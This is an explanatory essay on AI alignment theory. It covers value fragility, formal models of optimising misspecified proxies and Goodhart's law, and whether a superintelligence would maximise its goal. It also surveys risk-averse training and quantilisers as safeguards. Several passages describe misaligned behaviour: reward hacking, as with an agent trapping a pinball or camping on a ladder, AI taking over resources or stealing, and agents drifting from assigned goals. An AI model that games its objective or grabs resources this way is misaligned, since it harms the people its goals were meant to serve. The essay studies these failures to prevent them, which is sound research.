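Suppose an AI gives too little weight to variety. If it plans trips for a travel company, customers will complain about going to the same beach every year, and the company will fix the AI. If an AI with the same error controls the whole future and nobody can change it, people might be sent to that beach every year forever.

The kind of error also matters. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the true value function plus something else. If the extra part can never add more than a small amount, the resulting world will be good, for the same reason that a cap on the marks for tea made the green-tea AI harmless. The post concludes that values are "reasonably robust" once somebody has fully spelled them out, and that the danger lies in defining them.

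An omission is more dangerous because nothing limits how much of the missing thing the AI might give up, though it might not give up any. A commenter on the same post points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anybody trying to maximise it. Something people value might likewise survive as a side effect of the AI pursuing its goals. An AI whose goal was to make the greatest scientific discoveries might keep a varied society of curious researchers, if that were the best way to make them. But it would have no reason to keep the researchers once a more efficient way appeared, so this is a lucky possibility more than a safeguard.

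How much is lost also depends on whether the parts of human value can make up for one another. If they add up, a world without novelty still has the full value of its health, friendship and knowledge. Yudkowsky's examples depend on some parts being closer to multipliers, so that if one is zero, the total is zero. That is believable for conscious experience, since a world in which nobody feels anything arguably has no friendship or joy. It is less clear for novelty. A universe that repeated one perfect moment forever might still be worth more than one full of paperclips, even though it seems like a terrible waste.

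### Whether the argument applies to other people

Most people have friends whose values differ slightly from their own, and they don't think these friends would ruin the world if they became more capable. This seems like everyday evidence against value fragility. Grace develops the argument by describing human values as a region instead of a single point. Different people would probably hold somewhat different values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, the outcome should on average be no worse than one decided by other humans. The region of tolerable values may be wider still, because incentives make even quite bad people behave acceptably most of the time, although incentives would probably have less effect on a very capable AI.

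The evidence from friends is seriously limited, because nobody's friend has ever had complete control of the future and the power to turn every galaxy into whatever they considered best. Carlsmith says the way people live together now involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out". Courts, elections, competitors and the police limit what any one person can do. Slightly different values may cause little trouble in ordinary life only because people are weak, and the same differences could do harm if people had far more power.

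But this reply, if taken seriously, has an uncomfortable consequence, which is the main subject of Carlsmith's essay. If a slightly wrong goal leads an AI to a worthless future, a human with slightly different values, given the same power, should lead there too. The general argument about intense optimisation includes no threshold for how much values must differ before everything is lost, and nothing in it is specific to machines.

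Carlsmith finds signs of this in Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends think that endlessly repeating the best experience would be fine, or that blissful experiences don't need to be about anything real. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be something like paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar brains, similar styles of thinking and often the same friends, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians, in Carlsmith's telling, would seek nothingness. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, each regarding the others' universe as wasted. Ordinary selfishness creates the same problem even without philosophical disagreement, because each person wants good things for themselves.

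The same reasoning can extend to your future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion could change your values slightly. If any difference is fatal, you can't trust yourself next year with the future, and the only safe ruler is you at this exact moment. Carlsmith calls this lack of trust in anyone but oneself a "deeper atheism". He doesn't accept it, and neither does Yudkowsky, who has some faith in other humans, but Carlsmith argues that the reasoning needs something extra to stop it from going this far. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

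The most obvious candidate is that humans' values would converge if people reflected on them. Unlike an AI, humans have similar bodies, genes and brain structure to one another, and much of their upbringing in common. Carlsmith calls robust convergence a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another possibility is that people's selfish desires are satiable, so that they act on more generous values once everyone has plenty. But if human desires can be satiable, it might be possible to build an AI whose desires are too. A third possibility is that intensely optimising for similar goals doesn't produce outcomes as different as the argument supposes, which would be good news about slightly misaligned AI as well as about people.

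A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks the human comparison counts against a related claim, that adding powerful beings with different values to the world always makes it worse for you. Every new generation has somewhat different values and reduces your share of power, yet hardly anyone believes that eight billion people are worse for them than 800 million would be. This is a good objection to fearing every powerful being that isn't exactly like you, as long as the newcomers aren't warlike and don't band together against you. It doesn't refute value fragility, which is about handing the whole future to a single set of values, because population growth doesn't do that.

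The human comparison discredits the most sweeping version of the argument, that any difference in values, however small, loses nearly everything. That version implies that your own future would be almost worthless if you steered it after one more book had slightly changed your values. Doubting an abstract claim about extreme optimisation is far more reasonable than believing that. Yudkowsky has at times come close to the sweeping version. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact description of worthwhile happiness in 1,000 bytes of computer code and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI did with it would fall off rapidly. That may be true of random changes to code, where one wrong character can break a program, but it is much weaker evidence about the differences between people or the errors an AI makes when it learns from examples.

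*Value is Fragile* makes the narrower claim that some parts of human value are vital, and that an agent which lacked one of them and could shape everything would leave almost nothing worth having. The human comparison doesn't refute this, but it extends the worry to humans. A human ruler with unlimited power who sincerely saw no value in consciousness could do as much damage as an AI with the same gap, and being human is no guarantee against having that gap. It is therefore also an open question how much of the future's value an ordinary group of humans would achieve.

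Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power, not only about values. Societies have never relied on everyone having identical goals, so it may be a mistake to demand an AI that one could safely make dictator of the universe. But spreading power doesn't solve everything. A world divided between an AI that makes staples and another that makes drawing pins has no dictator, but it is hardly better than one full of paperclips. Somebody who cares about what humans care about would still need enough power to protect it.

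## What mathematical models show about optimising a slightly wrong goal

Small mathematical models can show when a nearly right goal produces a bad outcome. In most of them, as in the hospital example, the AI brings about whichever state of the world scores highest on its proxy. Whether that outcome is bad depends on what kind of error the proxy contains.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the proxy p and the true value v never differ by more than e in any state. Let B be the best state by true value, and C the state the AI chooses. Then:

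1. v(C) ≥ p(C) − e, because the proxy is off by at most e at C.
2. p(C) ≥ p(B), because the AI chose C over B.
3. p(B) ≥ v(B) − e, because the proxy is off by at most e at B.

Together these give v(C) ≥ v(B) − 2e, so the loss is at most 2e. This is why the hospital AI whose scores were never off by more than one mark could lose at most two marks. Greater intelligence doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it already assumes that the AI finds the state that scores highest on the proxy.

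But 2e may be large compared with the differences between the outcomes the AI can bring about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of this, which *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains step by step. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state worth 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which is worth −1 and leads to a prize. If the prize is worth 100, the agent then has to wait about 100 steps for its next chance, and it goes for the prize every time, it averages just under 1 per step.

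Suppose a developer knows that the intermediate state leads to the prize, and so gives it 5 marks instead of −1. The agent can now earn 5 proxy marks per step by staying there forever, compared with about 1 for seeking the prize. If it stays, its true average is −1, the worst possible. The error of 6 marks is small on a scale that runs to 100, but large compared with the gap between the best and worst achievable averages, which is less than 2 marks. Van Roy describes a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent that learned its goal from people's choices between short clips of play got stuck at the top of the ladder.

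### Leaving something out

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a lower bound. A robot gradually changes the world to raise a proxy score that depends on only some of the attributes. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have settled.

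Their main example is a system that recommends online content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero. The best state is then (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. A proxy that adds up only some of the attributes leads to these outcomes:

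| Attributes in the proxy | Final state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Revenue, engagement | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement, diversity | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| All four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Suppose the world starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. Its true value is 16, so optimising the proxy with two attributes eventually makes this world worse. If the system raises revenue and engagement evenly and wastes nothing, the true value first climbs to 20 and then falls. It is back at 16 when the world reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), where the proxy is at 14 out of a possible 14.14. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy's score lowers the true value by almost 2. Someone who watched only the early results would have no reason to expect this over-optimisation.

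Omitting one attribute from a long list may matter much less. Under the same kind of constraint, a proxy that includes J out of L equally important attributes preserves √(J/L) of the best achievable value. That is 71% for two out of four, but 99.5% for 99 out of 100. This result holds only because the attributes' values are added rather than multiplied, and none can fall below zero.

Omitting an attribute can also do far more harm if that attribute can fall a long way, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their Theorem 2. The theorem requires that, for every level of value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the resources allow is compact. Roughly, this means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than that level. Under this condition, optimising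 any incomplete proxy eventually makes the true value as low as you like, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In Neth's model, the true value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The AI maximises only x. If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness reaches about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness reaches only about 4.32, and the total drops to about −96. The AI gives up 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness because its goal doesn't include beauty.

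Compactness fails when some tradeoff stays worthwhile however many times it is repeated. Suppose instead that happiness and beauty can total at most 5 units, and that each unit of beauty is worth two of happiness. An AI that maximised beauty alone would keep swapping one unit of happiness for one of beauty. Each swap improves the world, so leaving happiness out of the AI's goal does no harm. Compactness is more plausible when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the one before, as is true of many things people want.

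Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the damage. A robot that keeps every omitted attribute constant can't make things worse, but it may not make them better. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement. People do better if they also keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then well-being for engagement until both were 5. This reaches the optimum with a proxy that never includes more than two attributes. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that they use proxies because they can't.

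### Worse than the best, or worse than today

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible. For example, if neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0, the AI ends up at (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

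The assumption is too strong because it excludes any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every state, even one with a beauty of minus a million, so the set is unbounded. Yet proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a worst possible world.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy pushes all omitted attributes to their minimum, so it can't lead to a best state when Minimal Balance holds. In this example, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), where beauty is well above its minimum, so Minimal Balance holds whatever state the world starts in.

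If Actual Balance holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave the world worse than it is now. It holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Without beauty, the world can be worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3) but fails for the start at (2, 2), which matches the outcome in each case.

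Optimising a proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails. In the recommendation example, a world without diversity can be worth as much as 17.3, and so can a world without well-being. Both values exceed the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails. The proxy with two attributes still does harm because it removes diversity and well-being together.

Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss to measure the damage. Ideal proxy loss, the kind used in the hospital example, is the value of the best achievable state minus the value of the final one. In the world of happiness and beauty, it is about 2.4, so finding out the true value function and optimising that instead would be worthwhile if doing so sacrificed less than 2.4 units of value. Actual proxy loss is the value of the present state minus the value of the final one. It is 1.75 for the start at (3, 3) and −0.25, an improvement, for the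 start at (2, 2).

The two balance conditions depend only on which states are better than others, not on how much better. Neth considers this a strength, since people may agree on a ranking even if they doubt that value has exact quantities. But it also means the conditions can't show whether a loss is large. In one of Neth's variations, an S-shaped curve compresses the same values into a range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Both conditions give the same answers, but the ideal loss shrinks from about 36% of the best achievable value to about 1%.

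### Errors that are rare but large

An AI's goal can include everything people care about and still be badly wrong about a few states of the world. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who can't give an AI exactly the right goal, but can guarantee that its goal passes a test of similarity to human values. They consider what happens as the AI becomes more powerful.

In this model, an optimiser takes a goal, a level of optimising power and initial probabilities for the states of the world, and returns new probabilities. With no power, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The expected score on the AI's goal never falls as power increases, and at unlimited power the AI is practically certain to reach a state that scores close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × score), where k is the optimising power, and then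 rescales the results to add up to 1.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if, for every optimiser and all initial probabilities, the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as optimising power grows. This definition is demanding because a proxy that is harmful with only some optimisers doesn't count. They also define partial catastrophes, in which the expected true value ends at or below some chosen level.

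In one railway example, people value four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The AI scores them the same way, except that it gives a 1 to the last setting, which crashes the trains. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected true value is 0.5 before any optimisation. With a Boltzmann optimiser, it falls to 0.49 at a power of 1, 0.26 at a power of 10 and less than 0.01 at a power of 50. A weak AI with this goal would look only slightly worse than chance, while a strong one would almost always crash the trains.

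Theorem 4.1 generalises the example to any finite world in which people rate states from 0 to 1, don't rate them all the same and consider none of them perfect. The test limits the share of states that the AI's goal may get wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if the test allows at least one wrong state. Copying the human ratings and changing the worst state's rating to 1 produces such a proxy. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so a test that allowed one error per million settings would still let such a proxy pass.

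The requirement is easier to meet if people consider some states perfect and their ratings take at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy then has to get every perfect state wrong as well as the worst one. If 10 out of 100 states are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 11. However, a proxy that isn't catastrophic under this definition could still lead to the worst state. If it rated the worst state equal to the ten perfect ones, some optimisers would choose the worst state, but the proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic because others would choose a perfect one.

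Theorem 5.1 covers worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test ignores small differences between the AI's scores and the human ones, and limits how often larger differences can occur. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy passes it. They start with the true value function and trim its highest values slightly. They then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, so the proxy scores that state highest. A second spike, down to 0, satisfies a technical condition. Both spikes can be made thin enough to pass the test. The 2e bound doesn't help, because the error at the top of the first spike is the largest possible.

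Random testing could easily miss such a spike. If the spike covered a billionth of all possible states, a million random checks would miss it 99.9% of the time. It might not look thin along any one dimension. In a world with 100 independent dimensions, a region that spans a tenth of each one makes up only one part in 10^100 of the whole.

Cross and colleagues stress that these theorems prove only that bad proxies exist and don't show that training finds them. They also call their spike not particularly natural. The construction requires that the AI's scores can change by any amount between neighbouring states. If there were a limit on how quickly both the scores and the true values could change, a tall spike would need a wide base, and a strict enough test would rule it out. The theorems therefore give good reason not to treat a low error rate as proof of safety, but they are weak evidence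 about how often training goes this wrong.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also prove a result about tradeoff proxies, assuming that more of any attribute is always better. A state is on the frontier if raising any attribute would mean lowering another. When the possible amounts of each attribute are limited, optimising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier, so the AI doesn't waste resources. But every frontier state ranks highest under some tradeoff proxy, so the worst possible result of optimising one is the frontier state that people like least (Theorem 6.1). In the restaurant example, that state has the most meals and no customer satisfaction.

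The shape of the frontier affects how much value is lost. Suppose the true value is 2a + b, but the AI maximises a + 2b, where neither a nor b can be negative. If a + b can be at most 1, the AI chooses a = 0 and b = 1, which is worth 1. The best choice was a = 1 and b = 0, worth 2, so half the value is lost. Now suppose that a² + b² can be at most 1. The best choice is a ≈ 0.89 and b ≈ 0.45, worth about 2.24. The AI chooses a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.89, worth about 1.79, so only about a fifth is lost. The AI keeps some of a in the second case because, as b approaches 1, each small increase in b requires a much larger cut in a, whereas on the straight frontier the trade is always one for one.

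The weights in this example are far off, since the AI values attribute a at half as much as b instead of twice as much. Smaller errors do much less damage. If the true weights and the AI's weights are drawn as arrows, the loss on the curved frontier depends on the angle between them. That angle is about 37 degrees here. At 10 degrees the loss would be 1.5%, and at 5 degrees about 0.4%. On the straight frontier, if the true weights are 1.01 and 1 and the AI swaps them, it gives up the more valuable attribute completely but loses only about 1% of the value.

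The 2e bound explains this. Neither attribute can exceed 1, so slightly wrong weights produce slightly wrong scores everywhere. The guarantee weakens as the amounts grow, because a tiny error in a weight matters if it multiplies an enormous quantity, as it did for the AI that gave a thousandth of a mark to every cup of green tea.

### Goodhart's law with random errors

Cross and colleagues choose their proxies to be as harmful as possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead treat the error, meaning the gap between the true goal and the measure being optimised, as random and calculate what usually happens. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how likely extremely large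 errors are (the tail of the error distribution).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign version. It models optimisation as keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. If the true goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold. If the goal and the error are also independent and the goal's variance is twice the error's, the expected true value is about two-thirds of the threshold when the threshold is high. Extreme errors are so rare on a bell curve that an extreme score is partly due to real quality. Among these top cases, however, the proxy becomes almost useless for telling which are better.

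Their other example has a heavy-tailed error, so enormous errors are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. An extremely high score is almost entirely due to error. The example also links large errors to low true values, so the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, it is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0001 at a threshold of 100. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster here if the error has a lighter tail. The outcome therefore depends on both how large errors can get and how they relate to the true goal.

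The error in the optimised goal may be heavy-tailed and unrelated to the true goal. If extremely good states are also much rarer than extreme errors, strong optimisation leads to a state about as good as a random one, as in Carlsmith's argument about extremal Goodhart. That isn't always a disaster, because a random answer from a well-trained language model may be quite good.

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require an exact mathematical description of what people want. They consider the strong version a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in any of the many respects the proxy doesn't constrain. They also call for a limit on optimisation. They are probably right that nobody can calculate the breaking point. Their claim that the strong version is a plausible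 default is less convincing, because not knowing what the tail looks like isn't evidence that it is heavy, and large errors don't produce the strong version if they are unrelated to the true goal.

### What the models assume, and how likely bad proxies are

Most of these results concern an AI that pursues one fixed proxy to its limit, in a world where nobody corrects it. They also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes. Cross and colleagues point out that calculating the probability of a catastrophe also requires a prior over proxies, meaning a probability for each goal that training might produce.

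A made-up prior for the railway example shows what this would add. Suppose training gets three of the four settings right and gives the fourth, which is equally likely to be any of them, a random score between 0 and 1. The trains crash only if the wrong setting is the crash setting (a 1 in 4 chance) and its score is above 0.9 (a 1 in 10 chance), so the probability of a crash is 2.5%. The average loss is 0.075, or about 8% of the best achievable value, whereas the worst proxy loses all of it.

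An error rate that is harmless in a small world can be ruinous in a larger one if the errors are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 settings, the best of which is worth 0.9, and each has a 1% chance of getting a random score. The probability that at least one setting gets a mistaken score above 0.9 is about 63%. With a million settings this is practically certain, and the AI will choose a setting that is no better on average than one picked at random. But an AI that is right about one setting is probably right about similar ones too, so assuming independence may greatly overstate the danger.

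Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar assumption about the true values instead of the errors. They calculate the minimum amount of information about people's values that a designer would have to give a highly capable AI to avoid catastrophe. This is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. The designer may need to identify more than one because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible.

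Suppose the best score is 1, the AI must average at least 0.5, and an AI with an unrelated goal would average a millionth. Suppose also that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The formula then gives a minimum of about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is tiny compared with the text that language models train on. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. They also prove that an AI with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the status quo with very little information.

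The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, however similar. They also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that this wouldn't much reduce the information the designer must provide, because outcomes in the same group tend to be possible or impossible together. But in their model, the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. If similar outcomes generally have similar values, an AI can learn about cases that nobody has listed, and the designer may need to provide far less information.

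A more realistic prior might favour simple goals, since there is evidence that machine learning does. This would make a spike at some arbitrary state unlikely, because describing its location takes extra information. But it might make omissions more likely, because a goal that ignores beauty is simpler than one that includes it. It would also do little to rule out a reversed sign, which adds only one symbol to the correct goal. Cross and colleagues caution that the probabilities depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity, so a useful prior would need further assumptions about which goals are simple for the training process.

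## Whether a superintelligence would push its goal to the extreme

The largest losses in these models come from an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can. Whether it matters that an AI goes that far depends on how wrong the goal is. A severely misaligned AI, such as one that only wants to make paperclips, would waste whatever it controls even without optimising hard, because it produces nothing people value. An AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would mostly act like one with the right ideas, until it searched far enough for the difference to show. Carlsmith, who draws this contrast, considers how far that is an open question.

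### From having a goal to maximising it

People who expect a superintelligence to push its goal to the extreme usually argue that it would need no special motive to do so. If an AI prefers more of something to less, and sees a way to get more without giving up anything it values, it has a reason to get more, and afterwards it has the same reason to continue. A superintelligence would have far more options than a weak AI, which soon runs out of them, so it would go much further in acting on the same preference.

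A mathematical argument seems to support this. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms that rule out such cycles, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical score, called a utility function. But as Neth points out, this theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function looks like. An AI whose utility function gives sitting still the highest score maximises it by doing nothing. The axioms are also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

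Training may not produce a maximiser either. Maier and colleagues criticise the common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will act to maximise it, because training always leaves some error. But they think the error is unlikely to be harmless. *Technical Report* (2025) studied how language-model agents drift from assigned goals, and found that every agent except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prone to substantial drift when it had to switch between goals. The agents strayed more by failing to act than by acting, and a relentless maximiser wouldn't neglect its goal like that. But these are old models, and they may have drifted because they lacked the skill to keep to their goals, a weakness developers have every reason to train away.

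An AI's values may also include rules about its own conduct, such as never lying. An AI can follow that rule perfectly without owning anything. By contrast, an AI that wants as few lies in the world as possible might deceive one person to stop ten others from lying, and could always use more resources to police more people. However, rules of conduct restrict how an AI pursues its other goals, not how far it pursues them, so an AI that never lies could still pursue a goal such as producing green tea on a galactic scale.

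Caring mainly about the near future would limit an AI's ambition more directly. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, something it receives in a century is worth about 1/14,000 as much as the same thing today. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After a few decades the discount outpaces that growth, so distant galaxies would be worth almost nothing to it, though it could still do a great deal of damage in the near term.

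### Linear and satiable values

An agent with linear values, such as the paperclip maximiser, gains twice as much from twice the resources, however much it already has. An agent with satiable values, such as a person who only wants a comfortable home, can get almost everything it wants from a small share of the available resources.

The table shows how much value three imaginary AIs would each get from a given share of the resources within reach, as a percentage of the value each would get from having all those resources. The satiable AI's value is 1 − e^(−10,000s), where s is its share. The mixed AI gives 99% of the weight to that satiable value and 1% to a linear one, and divides its resources between the two to maximize the weighted total.

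| Share of resources | Linear AI | Satiable AI | Mixed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.995% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The satiable AI would keep a guaranteed 0.1% rather than swap it for a coin toss for everything, while the linear AI would take the bet. But the satiable AI would still take more if it could do so without risk or giving anything up. The figures of 100% are rounded, and the formula never quite stops rising, so each extra galaxy still adds a tiny amount of value. The AI would lose that reason to take more only if extra resources added exactly nothing beyond some point. Even then, it might use spare resources to make sure it had reached that point, like the AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

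Suppose the mixed AI controls everything and spends a share x of its resources on its satiable value. Spending slightly more on that value adds satisfaction at a rate of 9,900e^(−10,000x), while spending more on the linear value always adds it at a rate of 0.01. The two rates are equal when x is about 0.0014. The AI would therefore devote about 0.14% of its resources to the value that makes up 99% of its concerns, and the other 99.86% to the remaining 1%. Its use of nearly all its resources depends on its most resource-hungry value, even though that value hardly affects how satisfied it is.

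If the satiable part were concern for people and the linear part were a wish for more tea, the AI would give people enormous wealth and turn almost everything else into tea. People with satiable values would lose very little, but those with linear values would lose nearly everything.

An AI with many separate values is more likely to have at least one that is linear in resources, meaning that each additional unit adds as much value as the last. If each of 20 values independently had a 5% chance of being linear, the chance that at least one was would be 64%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and an AI might have no linear values at all. The argument also assumes that the AI maximizes the sum of its values without any other constraint. An AI that cared enough about leaving other people's property alone, for example, might never touch most of the resources.

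### Training AI to be cautious about resources

Developers might be able to make AI systems satiable on purpose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training them to value extra money and computing power less the more they have, whatever their other goals turn out to be. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The aim is for a misaligned AI to prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on seizing much more.

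The recommended utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), has the same shape as the satiable one in the table. Here w is the AI's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the average of e^(−0.01w) over a coin toss between $100 and nothing is 0.684. A guaranteed $38 gives the same figure, so the AI values the coin toss at $38. It would still value the toss at $38 if it were already rich. This makes it easier for trainers to reward the right answer, because they don't need to know what else the AI owns or expects.

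An AI can also be too cautious to cooperate. Forethought imagines an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but a much more cautious AI would steal. A fairly wide range of α values would still work, since an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would still be very cautious when the stakes were high.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this preference by describing a character. They wrote a short first-person statement, which included the phrase "risk-averse, not timid", and showed it to a copy of the model. They then trained the original model, which did not see the statement, to imitate that copy. The training used open-ended situations, such as personal budgeting and research planning. The researchers kept simple menus of bets with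 numerical odds for the test.

Two of Google's Gemma models came close to matching the copies that could read the statement, but two of Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the test format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check the degree of caution. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more, which Dhoot and colleagues hadn't aimed for.

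For the preference to make an AI safe, it would have to hold when the stakes became vastly larger, because developers can't train an AI on real choices about galaxies. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious at low stakes and then raising the stakes to astronomical levels. Dhoot and colleagues describe earlier results of this kind as partial generalisation. The experiments are good evidence that developers can shape a model's choices in imaginary bets, but weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would act if the gains were real and within its reach. Caution about risk also wouldn't restrain an AI that could get more without taking any risk.

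### Quantilisers

Another approach is to leave the AI's goal as it is and limit how hard the AI searches. Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known design, the quantiliser, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a proxy and a trusted distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a human might be to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. When q is 1, it samples from the whole trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to the actions on the list.

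The quantiliser's guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks a, and c(a) the non-negative harm that action a causes.

1. The quantiliser either discards an action or divides its probability by q so that the total is 1 again. An action on the borderline may lose part of its probability first. Either way, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
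2. Multiplying by the harm gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose the hospital AI's proxy scores every plan correctly except those involving deliberate harm, which it scores highest, and that one in a million of the plans doctors might propose involves deliberate harm. A maximiser would certainly choose a harmful plan. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose one with probability at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The risk is that high only when every harmful plan falls in the top 1%. If harmful plans were no more common there than elsewhere, the risk would stay at one in a million.

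The guarantee holds even if we don't know which actions are harmful or how the proxy is wrong, but it requires a limit on the benefits that the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that without such a limit there is no guarantee. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but the top 1% of actions by proxy score might all be harmful.

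Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks with flawed rewards. In a pinball video game, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilisers learned from recordings of human play. Judged by the true standard, they beat the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the task with a hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. A quantiliser may therefore avoid a maximiser's worst behaviour but offer little beyond what people can already do.

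This is a serious difficulty for a superintelligence, whose purpose would be to do things that people can't. If only one in a trillion of the plans humans might try would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about a trillionth to have a good chance of finding one. The bound then multiplies a one-in-a-million risk of disaster by a trillion, and because the result is far greater than 1, it guarantees nothing. A quantiliser is only reassuring when disasters are much rarer than q in the trusted distribution.

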